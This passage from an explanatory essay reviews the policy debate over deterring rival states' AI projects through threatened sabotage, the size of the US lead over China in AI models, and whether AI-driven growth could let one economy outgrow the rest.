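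The threat is to strike first, before the project succeeds, unlike in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this is practical because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have poor security. They would aim the threat mainly at fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion.

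In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoid suspicion. He adds that the Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy.

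Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers object that a state might race anyway, because it would lose the programme by stopping just as surely as by being attacked. Suppose a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 on the attempt. It should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90 per cent. If sabotage also brought a further loss of 40, through damage or escalation, the threshold would fall to about 64 per cent. Threats to do more than wreck the project therefore deter better, but they also carry a greater risk of war.

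Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. They also argue that many of the dangers critics blame on MAIM would arise in any race, and that even a threat that failed to deter would force the leader to spend money on protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

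Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and disperse and harden their facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

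Much of this dispute is about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If so, MAIM would add a risk of war for little benefit. If progress were sudden, hardened facilities would protect the leader just when its rivals had most reason to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect MAIM to prevent dominance only for some years, until governments can verify what others are doing.

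### How far ahead the United States is

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is sceptical of MAIM. He and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

Most measurements suggest that the American lead over China is a matter of months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's overall ratings imply that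 GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks on which V4 had an even chance.

Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. News reports often give a much smaller gap because they compare scores, and, as with the science questions, a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3 per cent.

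The estimates also change quickly. In July 2026 a Chinese model overtook the leading American ones in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. Four months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output). CAISI's comparison over time covers only released models, so the gap between unreleased ones could be different.

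An eight-month lead is about a sixth as long as the nuclear monopoly, but it could matter more if AI research sped up. Suppose automated research made progress ten times faster, and a rival reached that stage eight months after the leader. By then the leader would have made progress that would take 80 months at today's pace. The rival would then speed up too, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into control within those eight months or find a way to hold the rival back.

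The leader may also change. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, and American ones 32 per cent. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson considers a route to dominance that needs no attack. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI lets an economy turn output into more AI and robot workers, its growth may speed up as it gets bigger. He models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k sets how strongly size raises growth. With k at 0.001, an economy of 60 initially grows at 6 per cent a year and one of 40 at 4 per cent.

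| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before the 17th year, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest could outgrow it by trading with one another. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent, if it rose as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

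The objection he finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. They can adopt inventions without paying to discover them, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and this would spread much of the new technology to other countries. Preventing that would take a large, coordinated effort and would make the leader poorer in the short run. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replies that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who know the secrets. Replacing them would do more to protect research than to protect robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

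Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. It might then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

Economic size alone would not give a single AI leader control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan even though the American economy was far larger than its own. A country with 99 per cent of world output could build far larger forces than everyone else combined, but it would still need a defence against other states' nuclear weapons before it could safely dictate terms to them.
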